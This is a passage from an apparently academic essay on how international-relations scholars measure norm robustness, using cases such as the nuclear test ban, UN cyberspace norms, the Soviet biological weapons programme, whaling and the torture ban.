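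Simmons and Jo conclude that the core norms of international criminal law are robust, but that their applicability remains disputed, and they see hints that the dispute is growing. The African Union complained that the International Criminal Court prosecuted only Africans. The United States asked governments around the world to promise never to surrender Americans to the court. Neither argued that genocide was acceptable or that those responsible should go free.

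This seems right, but almost anybody could accept the core norm. Simmons and Jo write that actors agree perpetrators must "in some fashion" be held accountable. A government can agree with that and still reject every court that might try its own officials. Norms with broader support tend to be less specific, because a wide coalition can often agree only on something vague. The more specific rule that ICC members must arrest the people the court wants has much less support. In 2015 South Africa, an ICC member, let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, fly home from a summit in Johannesburg, although the court wanted him on charges that included genocide.

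### Comparing the indicator sets

Accountability for atrocities thus looks strong on concordance and institutionalisation but would score worse on any scale that counted arrests. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed such a scale in 2019. According to Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann understand robustness as a mixture of validity (people accept the norm in what they say) and facticity (it guides what they do). They score concordance, third-party reactions to violations, compliance, and implementation (how far institutions have incorporated the norm).

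Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, starts from collective expectations, as Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon do, but focuses on how states apply established legal rules. She considers a norm stronger when expectations about its application are clearer, are held by more actors or more important ones, and cover more situations. The other schemes do not include the range of situations covered. Two equally clear and popular bans can differ in this respect if one applies in every war and the other only in wars between states.

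In *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, Lesch and Zimmermann sort the dimensions scholars have used into three groups: legal character and institutionalisation, compliance and implementation, and concordance. Their chapter is in *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations*, edited by Gholiagha, Orchard and Wiener. Anton Peez wrote the handbook's separate chapter on measurement. Peez, Lesch, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann have worked together on a book about disputed norms, so the handbook's treatment of robustness comes partly from one research group.

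| Set | What it includes | Does compliance count? | Do reactions to violations count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legro | Specificity, durability, concordance | Past violations, under durability | Yes, under durability |
| Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon | International concordance and institutionalisation | No | Not as a separate indicator |
| Simmons and Jo | Diversity of support among states and non-state actors; institutions at several levels; extent of challenges | Partly, as actions that show support | Partly, as defence of the norm against challengers |
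| Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | Concordance, third-party reactions, compliance, implementation | Yes | Yes |
| Stimmer | Clarity of expectations, number and importance of the actors who hold them, range of situations | No | Only as public agreement or dissent |
| Lesch and Zimmermann (review) | Legal character and institutionalisation, compliance and implementation, concordance | Yes | Not as a separate dimension |

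Every set of indicators includes some measure of acceptance. The main disagreement is over whether to include compliance, and much of it can be resolved by specifying the score's purpose. A score meant to explain compliance should not include it, but a researcher who only wants to know whether a norm is decaying can reasonably count violations as one sign of decay.

A single total also hides important differences between norms. If Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's four indicators are each scored from 0 to 3, a norm that every government praises and writes into law, but that nobody follows or defends, gets 3, 3, 0 and 0, for a total of 6. A norm that states follow and defend but have not declared or written down also gets 6. The two norms would need quite different remedies.

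### Votes, treaties and texts

Qualitative judgements work for a small number of norms. Researchers comparing hundreds of decisions across many countries need indicators they can count, and each indicator captures a different part of acceptance.

Votes are public and dated, but researchers have to decide how to interpret abstentions. Stimmer codes both approval and abstention in the Security Council as agreement, and codes disagreement only when a state dissents openly, such as through a veto or a public objection. Simmons and Jo treat the American and Chinese move from abstaining on Sudan to voting for the Libyan referral as a sign of broader support. Under Stimmer's rule, both governments count as agreeing both times. Her rule suits her question of whether states let an interpretation of law stand, but it would miss a gradual increase in support for the norm.

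Silence is even harder to interpret. Stimmer codes it as indecision before any interpretation has become dominant. Once one is about to prevail, or has no clear rival, she codes silence as tacit approval, reasoning that a state that disagreed would want to speak up before an unwanted precedent formed. That is plausible for a state with a large foreign ministry, but a small state may stay silent because it has no lawyer to spare for the subject or doesn't want to annoy an ally.

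Texts allow finer distinctions but are easy to misinterpret. Simmons and Jo counted the General Assembly resolutions that mentioned war crimes and crimes against humanity from 1993 to 2013, and found growing attention to both. Mentions show that governments thought a subject worth raising, but not that they agreed about it, and the count can also rise because more atrocities are committed. *Why international organizations commit*, by Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by separating deep commitment to a norm from shallow recognition of it in a large dataset of international organisations' policy decisions from 1980 to 2015. For example, adopting a policy on gender equality is a stronger commitment than mentioning it in a preamble, but a keyword search would count both.

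Ratification is a formal commitment with a known date, so it suits event history analysis. Kim (2025), in *Quantitative Approaches and Theory Evaluation in Norms Research*, calls this method "the whether and when test" and describes it as the most used quantitative approach in the field so far. The researcher follows every state year by year and estimates the chance that a state that has not yet adopted the norm will adopt it that year. If 5 of the 100 states outside a treaty join in one year, the rate for that year is 5 per cent. If 19 of the remaining 95 join the next year, the rate rises to 20 per cent. The researcher then tests which factors are associated with a higher rate, such as having neighbours that have already joined, depending on aid from members, or having recently become a democracy. States that never join stay in the analysis, so it isn't limited to successes.

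Event history analysis can show how a norm spreads and which explanation of the spread fits best. Kim adds that it helps researchers choose cases for closer study. A state that ratified twenty years before the model would have predicted is a good place to look for a cause the model left out. But the analysis usually drops a state once it has adopted the norm, so it provides no information about what happens afterwards. A treaty that every state joined quickly and then ignored would look like a great success. Researchers can model withdrawals instead, but these are rare, and a government that has lost interest in a norm seldom leaves the treaty.

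All of this depends on coding, which researchers check by having two people code the same documents independently. The share of documents on which they agree can mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. If two coders read 100 diplomatic speeches about genocide and each marks 90 as endorsing the norm, they would agree on 82 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If the coders actually agree on 90 speeches, kappa is 8 out of 18, or 0.44, while researchers often want around 0.8. Raw agreement is especially misleading for norms, because hardly anyone speaks in favour of genocide and the few dissenting speeches are the ones that matter. Coders can also agree and both be wrong. For example, two students trained by the same professor may share her habit of treating a polite abstention as support.

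### Should powerful states count for more?

The same norm can appear to have broad or narrow support, depending on how states are weighted. The ICC has the support of about 120 of the 193 members of the United Nations, or 62 per cent. Weighting by population makes the figure much lower, because six of the ten most populous countries, including China, India and the United States, are not members of the court. Weighting by military power lowers it further, because none of the four strongest states is a member.

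Some states arguably deserve extra weight because they have more influence over whether a norm survives. When the Security Council can settle a question, Stimmer concentrates on its five permanent members, because any of them can block a decision. She also includes courts and campaign networks where they have authority or real influence. However, the findings on power are mixed. In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found that the relative power of a norm's challengers mattered in their historical cases. In their contemporary cases, challengers turned against the norm itself when they thought international institutions did not follow fair procedures. The African Union's complaint against the ICC was largely about procedural fairness. Dal Mastio and Panizza report that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had earlier found that challengers' power mattered less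 than how firmly institutions embedded the norm and what form the challenge took.

Giving great powers more weight also risks circularity. The norms they favour will score as robust almost by definition, so a later finding that robust norms have powerful supporters would be a product of the weighting. A great power's refusal to accept a norm can even be evidence that other states hold it. The United States would have had little need to collect promises of non-surrender if it had thought no state was likely to surrender an American.

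It is better to weight states by what the norm requires of them. Any country that a wanted president could visit may have to decide whether to arrest him, so there is a good case for giving South Africa and Russia equal weight on that duty. Forbearance norms are different, because some of their supporters have nothing to forgo. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine countries that possessed such weapons took part in the negotiations. The ban therefore has a clear majority among all states and no support among those with a nuclear arsenal to give up. Publishing both figures is more honest than averaging them. The majority can still put pressure on the nine, but its size is not evidence that any of them has accepted the norm.

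## Compliance and the gap between words and conduct

A government can vote for a norm at the United Nations and break it the same week. Counting how many states do what the norm requires measures conduct rather than words, but the count is nearly always high, often for reasons that have little to do with the norm.

### Compliance among the tempted

Suppose a hundred states accept a ban on some weapon. Only ten could build it, six of those ten expect to gain from having it, and three of the six build it. The compliance rate is 97 per cent across all states, 70 per cent among those able to build the weapon, and 50 per cent among those that also expect to gain from it. Most of the 97 per cent comes from the ninety states that could not build the weapon, and their compliance is no evidence that the ban restrains anyone.

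The raw rate can also rank norms in the wrong order. Suppose all hundred states can open foreign diplomats' mail, eighty want to, and sixteen do. Compliance with the norm against it is 84 per cent, well below the figure for the weapons ban. But 80 per cent of the tempted states complied, compared with only half under the weapons ban.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. A treaty that required more would probably have lower compliance but might still change behaviour more.

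Counting only the states that were tempted to break a norm is a better measure but a harder one, because a researcher has to decide which states were tempted. If she infers temptation from the breach itself, every tempted state will have broken the norm and compliance will always be zero. She also misses the norm's successes if she subtracts the losses that the norm causes. Suppose a state would gain 5 from a breach and lose 8 in reputation. Because it expects a net loss, she might conclude that it was never tempted and leave out a case in which the norm worked. She has to estimate the gain from a breach before subtracting any losses caused by the norm itself.

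Even then, the measure understates the strength of the most settled norms. It leaves out governments that were never tempted to commit the forbidden act, although the norm may be the reason they never considered it. The samples are also small. If three of six tempted states comply, a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval for the compliance rate runs from about 12 to 88 per cent, so it is often better to report a list of cases with a paragraph on each.

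### Four combinations

Words and conduct can each be strong or weak, and every combination has more than one explanation. "Words" here covers statements, votes and treaties.

| Words | Conduct | What it may mean | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | A robust norm; or nobody is tempted; or violators are hiding their breaches | The ban on biological weapons, as it looked in 1985 |
| Strong | Weak | Governments endorsed the norm because it cost them nothing; or a real norm is facing unusual temptation | United Nations norms for cyberspace |
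| Weak | Strong | A norm so settled that nobody discusses it; or plain self-interest | India and nuclear testing since 1998 |
| Weak | Weak | No norm; or one that has died or is only beginning | Limits on bombing cities between the world wars |

India's case shows how much a state's recorded support for a norm can depend on which statements the coder counts. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so a coder who looks only at treaties would record weak stated support for the norm against testing. But India also declared a unilateral moratorium after those tests and has kept to it.

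The table is most useful for deciding what to check next. If stated support and compliance are both strong, the researcher needs to check whether anyone was tempted to break the norm and whether anyone broke it secretly. If only stated support is strong, she needs to check whether violators deny what they did and how others respond.

### Nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. To do so, it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and that India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

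States have nevertheless almost stopped testing nuclear weapons. They set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the test ban treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards, six of them in North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

The compliance rate depends on the unit and on which states are counted. From 1997 to 2025, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in one year each and North Korea in five. Across all 193 members of the United Nations, that is seven breaches in nearly 5,600 state-years, or 99.9 per cent compliance. Across only the nine states that now have nuclear weapons, it is seven in 261, or 97 per cent. Six of those nine states, or 67 per cent, did not test at all in this period. The three that tested had never signed the treaty, so the rate among nuclear-armed signatories is 100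 per cent, provided that none of them tested in secret.

Some of these states did give something up. The United States last tested in 1992, and since 1994 it has spent billions of dollars on supercomputer modelling and other methods to keep its arsenal reliable without explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Such a burdensome workaround can be evidence that a state was tempted to test. But as the modelling improves, a test would add less, so American restraint is weaker evidence of a robust norm today than it was in the 1990s.

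In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a few days later he accused Russia and China of testing in secret. Both denied it, and Moscow said it would test only if Washington did so first. In February 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details of one alleged Chinese test. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports his claim that instruments in Kazakhstan had detected a magnitude 2.75 explosion on 22 June 2020, which China had probably muffled by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China called the allegations outright lies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images of the test site. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the ban, said it had detected nothing consistent with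 a nuclear test, but that its stations can pick up only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

In March 2026 another American official, Thomas DiNanno, told the Senate that China's tests were in the hundreds of tons, which is mostly below what the stations can detect. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but it isn't. The signatories' perfect record therefore covers only explosions large enough for the network to detect. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones (NNSA 2026).

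By October 2026 no state was openly violating the ban on nuclear testing, and nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The CTBTO, the monitoring organisation, announced that Tonga's signature and ratification that summer had brought the totals to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, but Tonga has no nuclear weapons to test. Meanwhile, Washington and Moscow had both made their restraint depend on what others did. Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm partly because they believe others do. If she is right, a false accusation that people believe could damage the ban about as much as a real test.

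### Norms for cyberspace

In 2015 a United Nations group of government-appointed experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The General Assembly called on every member, without a vote, to be guided by the experts' report. According to Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, no state is on record as explicitly opposing the norms. In 2025 the member states reaffirmed them and agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026.

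On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did about ten billion dollars of damage worldwide. Russia denied responsibility for both.

In February 2025 the United States used a session of the United Nations working group on cybersecurity to condemn China for establishing access to the networks of critical infrastructure around the world. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* reports that China's delegate responded by asking the Americans to assure the world that they had never done the same. Neither side defended the practice, and both treated it as shameful. This is some evidence that a norm exists, though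 it evidently does not stop intelligence services from breaking it.

CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* claims that the gap between what states have agreed to and what they do in cyberspace has never been wider. Nobody has the figures to support this. Many operations stay secret, so the count of breaches is incomplete, and nobody outside government knows how many attacks officials considered and rejected. More states can mount cyberattacks than in 2015, so breaches could become more common even if states tempted to attack held back as often as before.

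Endorsing the norms committed governments to very little, since the norms are voluntary. The working group's checklist of practical steps for carrying them out was a harder test. It had wide support, but negotiators left it out of the final report as part of a compromise over whether to develop new norms. Calls for stricter rules are also an unreliable sign of commitment. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that at the July session Russia and some other states wanted new rules to be legally binding, while most Western governments wanted them to stay voluntary. A coder who counted support for binding rules as support for restraint would rank Russia above the Western governments that blame it for some of the worst attacks.

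The norms still have some use. France and Czechia have both cited them when publicly blaming another state for an attack. Without an agreed standard, they could have complained of damage but would have had more trouble explaining which expectation the attacker had violated.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and became one of the three governments that keep its official records, along with the United States and Britain. Around the time the treaty came into force, Moscow greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague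 and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could check. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

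In 1985 the Biological Weapons Convention had about a hundred parties and no proven violation. The Soviet Union was secretly violating it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history, but counting that violation would have lowered the compliance rate by only one point, to 99 per cent. The drop would have been far larger if the rate had covered only the few states able to build such an arsenal. The United States was one of them, but its compliance showed little about the treaty's influence, because President Nixon had already given up the country's biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

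Words and conduct were also not independent checks on each other. A researcher who doubted Soviet speeches would have turned to Soviet behaviour, but the government controlled almost all the evidence about that too. When a norm's violators can hide what they do, the "strong words, strong conduct" row of the table should read "strong words, no known breach".

### What hiding a breach reveals

Soviet secrecy about biological weapons may be evidence that the norm against them mattered, since Moscow would have had less reason to hide them if nobody had cared, but there were also military reasons for secrecy. Disclosure might have led the United States to restart its own programme and cancel out the Soviet advantage. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had long believed the Americans had a secret programme, but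 they could still have kept quiet out of ordinary military caution.

The Soviet government also hid many things that no treaty forbade. It left nuclear cities off the map and concealed a serious accident at a plutonium plant in 1957. To learn anything about the norm, we would have to show that it hid the biological programme more carefully than lawful military work. Biopreparat's civilian cover suggests that it did. The tainted-meat story is weaker evidence, because a government that lied about a nuclear accident might well have lied about an anthrax leak even if no treaty had banned biological weapons.

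The two explanations are easier to distinguish when the victim cannot retaliate. Ethiopia had no gas in 1935, so Italy had little reason to fear retaliation in kind. The Italian government still censored reports of its gas attacks, and the defence ministry did not acknowledge them until 1996. Military fear cannot explain this secrecy. Mussolini's government was worried about foreign opinion and harsher sanctions, and both worries depended on other people objecting to gas, but they weren't strong enough to stop the attacks.

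Open violation is ambiguous as well. North Korea announces its nuclear tests, which could mean it feels no shame about them. But a weapon deters only enemies who know about it, so even a government that minded the criticism would have a reason to announce its tests.

In cyberspace, secrecy and deniability are weak evidence of a norm's strength because they serve so many purposes. At the Global Mechanism's July session, delegates complained that states were using criminals and activist hackers as proxies to keep their involvement deniable, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, an AI-assisted summary that staff revised. Proxies spare a government embarrassment and also make it harder for the victim to know whom to retaliate against.

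A government that praises a norm while breaking it may not respect the norm at all, but it evidently believes that others do. Its hypocrisy is therefore better evidence of its audience's attitudes than of its own. Because a norm is a shared expectation, the government's belief about others is worth recording, though it may have misjudged its audience.

### Rhetorical adaptation

States that cannot hide a violation usually have to talk about it. Jennifer Dixon, who co-wrote the study that defined norm strength as collective expectation, describes how states use a norm's content to resist pressure from it or make their violations look smaller. She calls this rhetorical adaptation and distinguishes four strategies. A state may disregard the norm, avoid it by describing its conduct as something the norm doesn't cover, interpret it so that the conduct seems to comply, or signal respect for it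 without changing much.

One of her cases is how Turkey has presented the killing of Ottoman Armenians during the First World War. For decades Turkish officials mostly kept quiet about it abroad. As international attention grew, they increasingly used the language of the Genocide Convention to argue that the Ottoman government had moved the Armenians for wartime security and had not intended to destroy them as a group. Her other case is Japan, where governments expressed remorse for the war while officials and politicians kept disputing the scale of the Nanjing massacre.

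Counting words can be a misleading way to measure a norm's strength. When Turkish diplomats began to argue about the definition of genocide, they referred to the norm more often than before, but they did so to reject the charge. A keyword search would record greater engagement, which would be partly accurate, because a government that felt no pressure could have stayed silent.

Adaptation also makes a state easier to rebut. Once Turkish officials had made intention the issue, historians could answer them with telegrams and court records. A government that says only that the past is nobody's business makes fewer claims that critics can dispute with evidence.

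Adaptation is hard to tell from honest disagreement, since states sometimes sincerely read a rule differently. A government is probably sincere if it proposed its reading before anyone criticised its conduct and applies the same reading to its enemies. A reading that appears after the first accusation and changes with each new one deserves less trust.

### Evasion

A state can also evade a norm without breaking the law. Búzás developed a theory of such evasion in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?* (2018). When diplomats turn a norm into a treaty, they never capture it completely, so some acts are legal but still violate the norm. A government under pressure both to obey the law and to do what the norm forbids can choose such acts.

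His cases concern racial equality and the Roma, Europe's largest ethnic minority. In the summer of 2010, French police cleared Roma camps and the government sent many of their inhabitants to Romania and Bulgaria, often paying them 300 euros to leave "voluntarily". In a circular, the interior ministry told officials to give priority to Roma camps. When the circular leaked, the ministry replaced it with one about illegal camps in general, and the expulsions continued. The European Commission threatened legal action but dropped the threat after France promised to amend its law on free movement. In the Czech Republic, education officials had placed many Roma children in special schools for pupils with mild mental disabilities. A 2004 law abolished that category of school, but many of the schools continued under another name with a similar curriculum.

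A state can claim to comply with a norm by reading it narrowly. The German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, while the 1899 Hague declaration prohibited projectiles that spread gas. American lawyers narrowed the definition of torture after 2001. Planting access in another country's power grid may be another example, because the cyber norm concerns operations that damage infrastructure or impair its use, and a dormant intrusion has not yet done either.

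Counting evasion as non-compliance can lower even the compliance rate among tempted states. In the invented example, three of the six tempted states kept to the ban. If two of those three built a weapon just outside the ban's wording, legal compliance among the tempted states would stay at 50 per cent, but only one of the six would have complied with the norm.

A researcher who counts evasions, however, has to say what the rule was for, and governments may disagree about that. *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions* objects to treating compliance simply as behaviour that matches legal rules, since its meaning depends on what we take law to be. The United States and Russia, for example, have both carried out subcritical nuclear experiments, which use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. These are lawful if the test ban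 forbids only nuclear explosions, which is what its first article does. But the preamble also refers to constraining the development and improvement of nuclear weapons, and on that reading a state could keep a perfect record of compliance while evading part of the treaty's purpose.

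## Disputing a norm's validity and disputing its application

A government can defend its subcritical nuclear experiments by arguing that the test ban covers only explosions. It could also argue that no state should have to give up testing. Both would count as challenges to the ban, but a government that makes only the first argument still accepts that states should not set off nuclear explosions.

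Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that this difference largely decides whether a dispute strengthens or weakens a norm. Applicatory contestation is a dispute about whether an accepted norm covers a given case, or what it requires there. Validity contestation is a challenge to whether the norm should bind anyone. (The 2013 paper uses the word "justificatory" for this, which can confuse, because a government that pleads for an exception is also justifying itself.)

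### Justifying a rule and applying it

The distinction comes from the legal philosopher Klaus Günther, who worked within Jürgen Habermas's discourse theory. In this theory, a norm is valid only if everyone subject to it could agree to it in an open discussion, so its authority depends on reasons more than on enforcement. Günther distinguished justifying a norm, which means asking whether everyone could accept it as a general rule, from applying it, which means asking whether it fits a particular situation, given all the relevant features.

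Suppose a woman has promised to go to a friend's party, but on the way she finds an injured neighbour and drives him to hospital instead. She will probably tell her friend that she had to help, and the two may then have a clearer idea of when it is acceptable to break a promise. But if she says that nobody has to keep promises, her friend will stop relying on them.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann apply the same reasoning to states. The drafters of a treaty can't foresee every situation it will have to cover. Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, gives the example of the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, whose drafters did not know that the internet would let governments spy on people abroad. Every norm therefore provokes arguments about its application. A government that says a norm doesn't cover its case implies that the norm binds it in other cases. If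 the parties settle the argument, everyone knows more precisely what the norm requires and can more easily recognise the next breach.

A challenge to a norm's validity affects the obligation itself. As more governments doubt that they owe one another the conduct a norm requires, fewer criticise breaches, and the consequences of breaking the norm become milder. The norm decays once breaches are widespread and nobody describes them as breaches any more.

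Disputes over application help a norm only if the parties settle them, at least for a while. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann therefore see a warning sign when a dispute turns from application to validity or becomes constant. If states argue endlessly about what a norm requires, they can't tell who is breaking it, even if they all approve of it.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also predict that precise norms will attract fewer disputes over application than abstract ones, and that duties to refrain will attract fewer than duties to act. A duty to rescue people from massacre leaves open who should act, when and by what means, whereas a ban on torture only requires everyone not to do it. Comparing norms by counting disputes would therefore be misleading. Ten disputes a year might be normal for a duty to rescue, but the same number over a precise ban could mean that someone is looking for a way around it.

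The prediction is plausible but has clear exceptions. A government that badly wants to do something forbidden has good reason to have lawyers study the exact wording of the ban. The 1936 submarine protocol imposed a precise duty to refrain, but governments still argued over what counted as a merchant vessel. They have also argued for decades about where harsh treatment ends and torture begins.

### The responsibility to protect

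In 2001 an international commission proposed that a state's sovereignty should depend on whether it protects its people. At a United Nations summit in 2005, governments adopted a weaker version of this idea, the responsibility to protect, without a vote. Each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should help it do so. If a state fails badly, the others should be ready to act through the Security Council. The commission had also wanted criteria for the use of force and restraint in using vetoes, but governments left these out.

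Governments began arguing about the responsibility to protect within months of agreeing to it. Several backed away from the agreement in 2006, while the Security Council was negotiating a resolution to endorse it. In 2008 a cyclone struck Myanmar, and the ruling junta refused foreign help. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke the responsibility to protect and deliver aid without the junta's consent, but other governments would not agree. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. The bombing campaign ended with the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, and critics said it had turned into regime change. Russia and China then vetoed resolutions on Syria.

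Deitelhoff and Zimmermann reject some observers' conclusion that the norm was already fading. They argue that hardly anyone denied that states must protect their people from atrocities, or that others should step in when a state massively fails. Governments were arguing about which emergencies count and how far an intervention may go. Kouchner's failure even made the norm clearer, because it established that a natural disaster does not count unless the government is responsible for mass harm. In 2009 a large majority in the General Assembly chose not to renegotiate the 2005 text.

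This was a reasonable judgement in 2013, but it looks less secure now. In 2021 the General Assembly voted by 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to put the responsibility to protect on its annual agenda, and China and Russia voted against. A government can oppose an agenda item without rejecting the duty to prevent genocide, but governments that had once agreed without a vote were now openly divided. They have also argued about military intervention for about twenty years without settling it, so this dispute may count as constant.

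### The ban on commercial whaling

Governments set up the International Whaling Commission after the Second World War to manage whaling, and at first it let whalers catch far too many whales. In the 1970s environmental groups began campaigning against whaling and encouraged countries with no whaling industry to join the commission and vote. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, with exemptions for scientific research and for indigenous communities that live partly on whales. The United States threatened to restrict fish imports from countries that kept hunting. By the end of the 1980s commercial whaling had stopped.

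Early disputes concerned exemptions from the whaling ban. The Makah, an indigenous people in the north-western United States, wanted to resume whaling seventy years after they had stopped, industrial whalers having emptied their waters, but the commission's exemption required an unbroken tradition. Japan killed hundreds of whales a year under research permits and worked hard to argue that this was legal. Both the Makah and Japan could make their case without challenging the ban itself.

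During the 1990s the objections became more fundamental. Scientists found that some whale populations, including some minke populations, were not endangered, yet the anti-whaling majority blocked proposals to allow limited hunting. Norwegians and Icelanders argued that people may use any natural resource sustainably. Several Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whaling objected to Western environmentalists telling the rest of the world what to eat. In 2006 the pro-whaling states passed a resolution against the moratorium by a single vote, but lifting it required a three-quarters majority.

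Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give two reasons for this shift. Anti-whaling campaigners refused to compromise, and their sanctions and attacks on whaling ships made whaling a matter of national principle in countries where it hardly mattered economically. The commission also had no neutral body to rule on disputed cases, so each argument went back to a divided membership.

The norm against whaling lost support without a large rise in whaling, because commercial catches were small and people were eating less whale meat. Conduct alone would therefore have revealed little of this loss. In 2012 Norway and Iceland caught 516 minke whales commercially, Japan caught 424 whales under research permits, and indigenous communities caught 381. All the hunters claimed a legal basis. Norway and Iceland had lodged formal objections to the moratorium, as the whaling treaty allowed.

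Settling a dispute over a norm may not simply strengthen it. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exemption for scientific whaling. The ruling clarified the exemption, but in 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Japan also stopped whaling in the Antarctic, so compliance with the norm improved there even though the commission had lost a member.

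Researchers also have to decide what the norm was. The moratorium's supporters had defended it as a temporary measure while scientists studied whale stocks, and its text provided for a review by 1990. A proposal to resume hunting minke whales disputed the norm's validity if the norm was "do not hunt whales commercially", but applied the norm if it was "do not hunt until stocks are known to be healthy". Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's interpretation fits the later attacks on Western environmentalism well, but the argument for hunting minke whales is harder to classify.

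### Six disputed norms

In their 2023 book, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the argument on more cases. Four are contemporary: the bans on torture and commercial whaling, the responsibility to protect, and the duty to prosecute atrocities. The other two are practices that governments once accepted and later outlawed: privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels, and the transatlantic slave trade. For each case, the researchers asked what kind of challenge the norm faced and how its robustness changed.

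They conclude that norms are likely to weaken when challengers dispute the validity of the norms' core claims, and to remain robust when disputes concern application and do not become permanent. According to Stimmer, they expect a validity challenge to weaken a norm once enough states support the challenge, including states whose cooperation the norm depends on. To limit their own discretion, they define a norm's core claims as those that states considered central when first setting the norm.

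This test is partly circular because concordance is one of the study's indicators of robustness. A speech that rejects the norm counts as a validity challenge and also lowers the robustness score, so the two will be correlated even if the speech has no further effect. The other indicators would provide better evidence, especially whether states comply less or stop criticising violators after the challenge.

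In the contemporary cases, perceived unfairness explains better than power does why challengers turn to disputing a norm's validity. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff 2024) illustrates this by comparing American challenges to the ban on torture with African challenges to the International Criminal Court.

After the attacks of September 2001, American interrogators used waterboarding, which simulates drowning, and other harsh methods on terrorism suspects. In 2002 government lawyers wrote that physical pain was torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The administration also argued that the law of war, rather than the Convention against Torture, governed its prison at Guantánamo. President George W. Bush repeatedly said that the United States did not torture. The Committee against Torture, an expert body that monitors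 the convention, questioned American officials and rejected their main arguments. The United States largely abandoned its interpretations as criticism grew, and the challenge did not spread to the wider human rights system.

African governments objected to the International Criminal Court's pursuit of Sudan's president. According to Lesch and colleagues, the court and the Security Council did not respond to this criticism, and the objections spread and hardened. The torture committee, by contrast, was part of a less hierarchical system and allowed the debate to continue.

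The comparison is useful, but the cases also differ in other ways. Other states had little reason to join the American challenge, whereas many African governments shared a grievance. The United States also elected a new president, Barack Obama, who formally ended the programme in 2009. The comparison does show that a challenger's power is not enough to change a norm. The strongest state in the world failed to change the ban on torture, while much weaker states did more damage to the duty to prosecute.

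### Does every challenge cost something?

The political scientist Ryder McKeown was more pessimistic about the torture debate. In a 2009 article on the "slow death" of the norm against torture, he argued that norms "will always lose some salience" when someone challenges them in public, even if their defenders push back successfully. On this view, a norm is strongest when nobody thinks of questioning it. Once officials and television guests have discussed how much pain is acceptable, people can no longer treat the question as unthinkable.

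Later American politics partly supports McKeown. During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and worse. Years of national debate over the practice had made this easier for a candidate to say. But after taking office he deferred to his defence secretary, who opposed it, and the interrogation programme did not return. The ban had become less effective at keeping such proposals out of politics, but it still had enough support to stop this one from being carried out.

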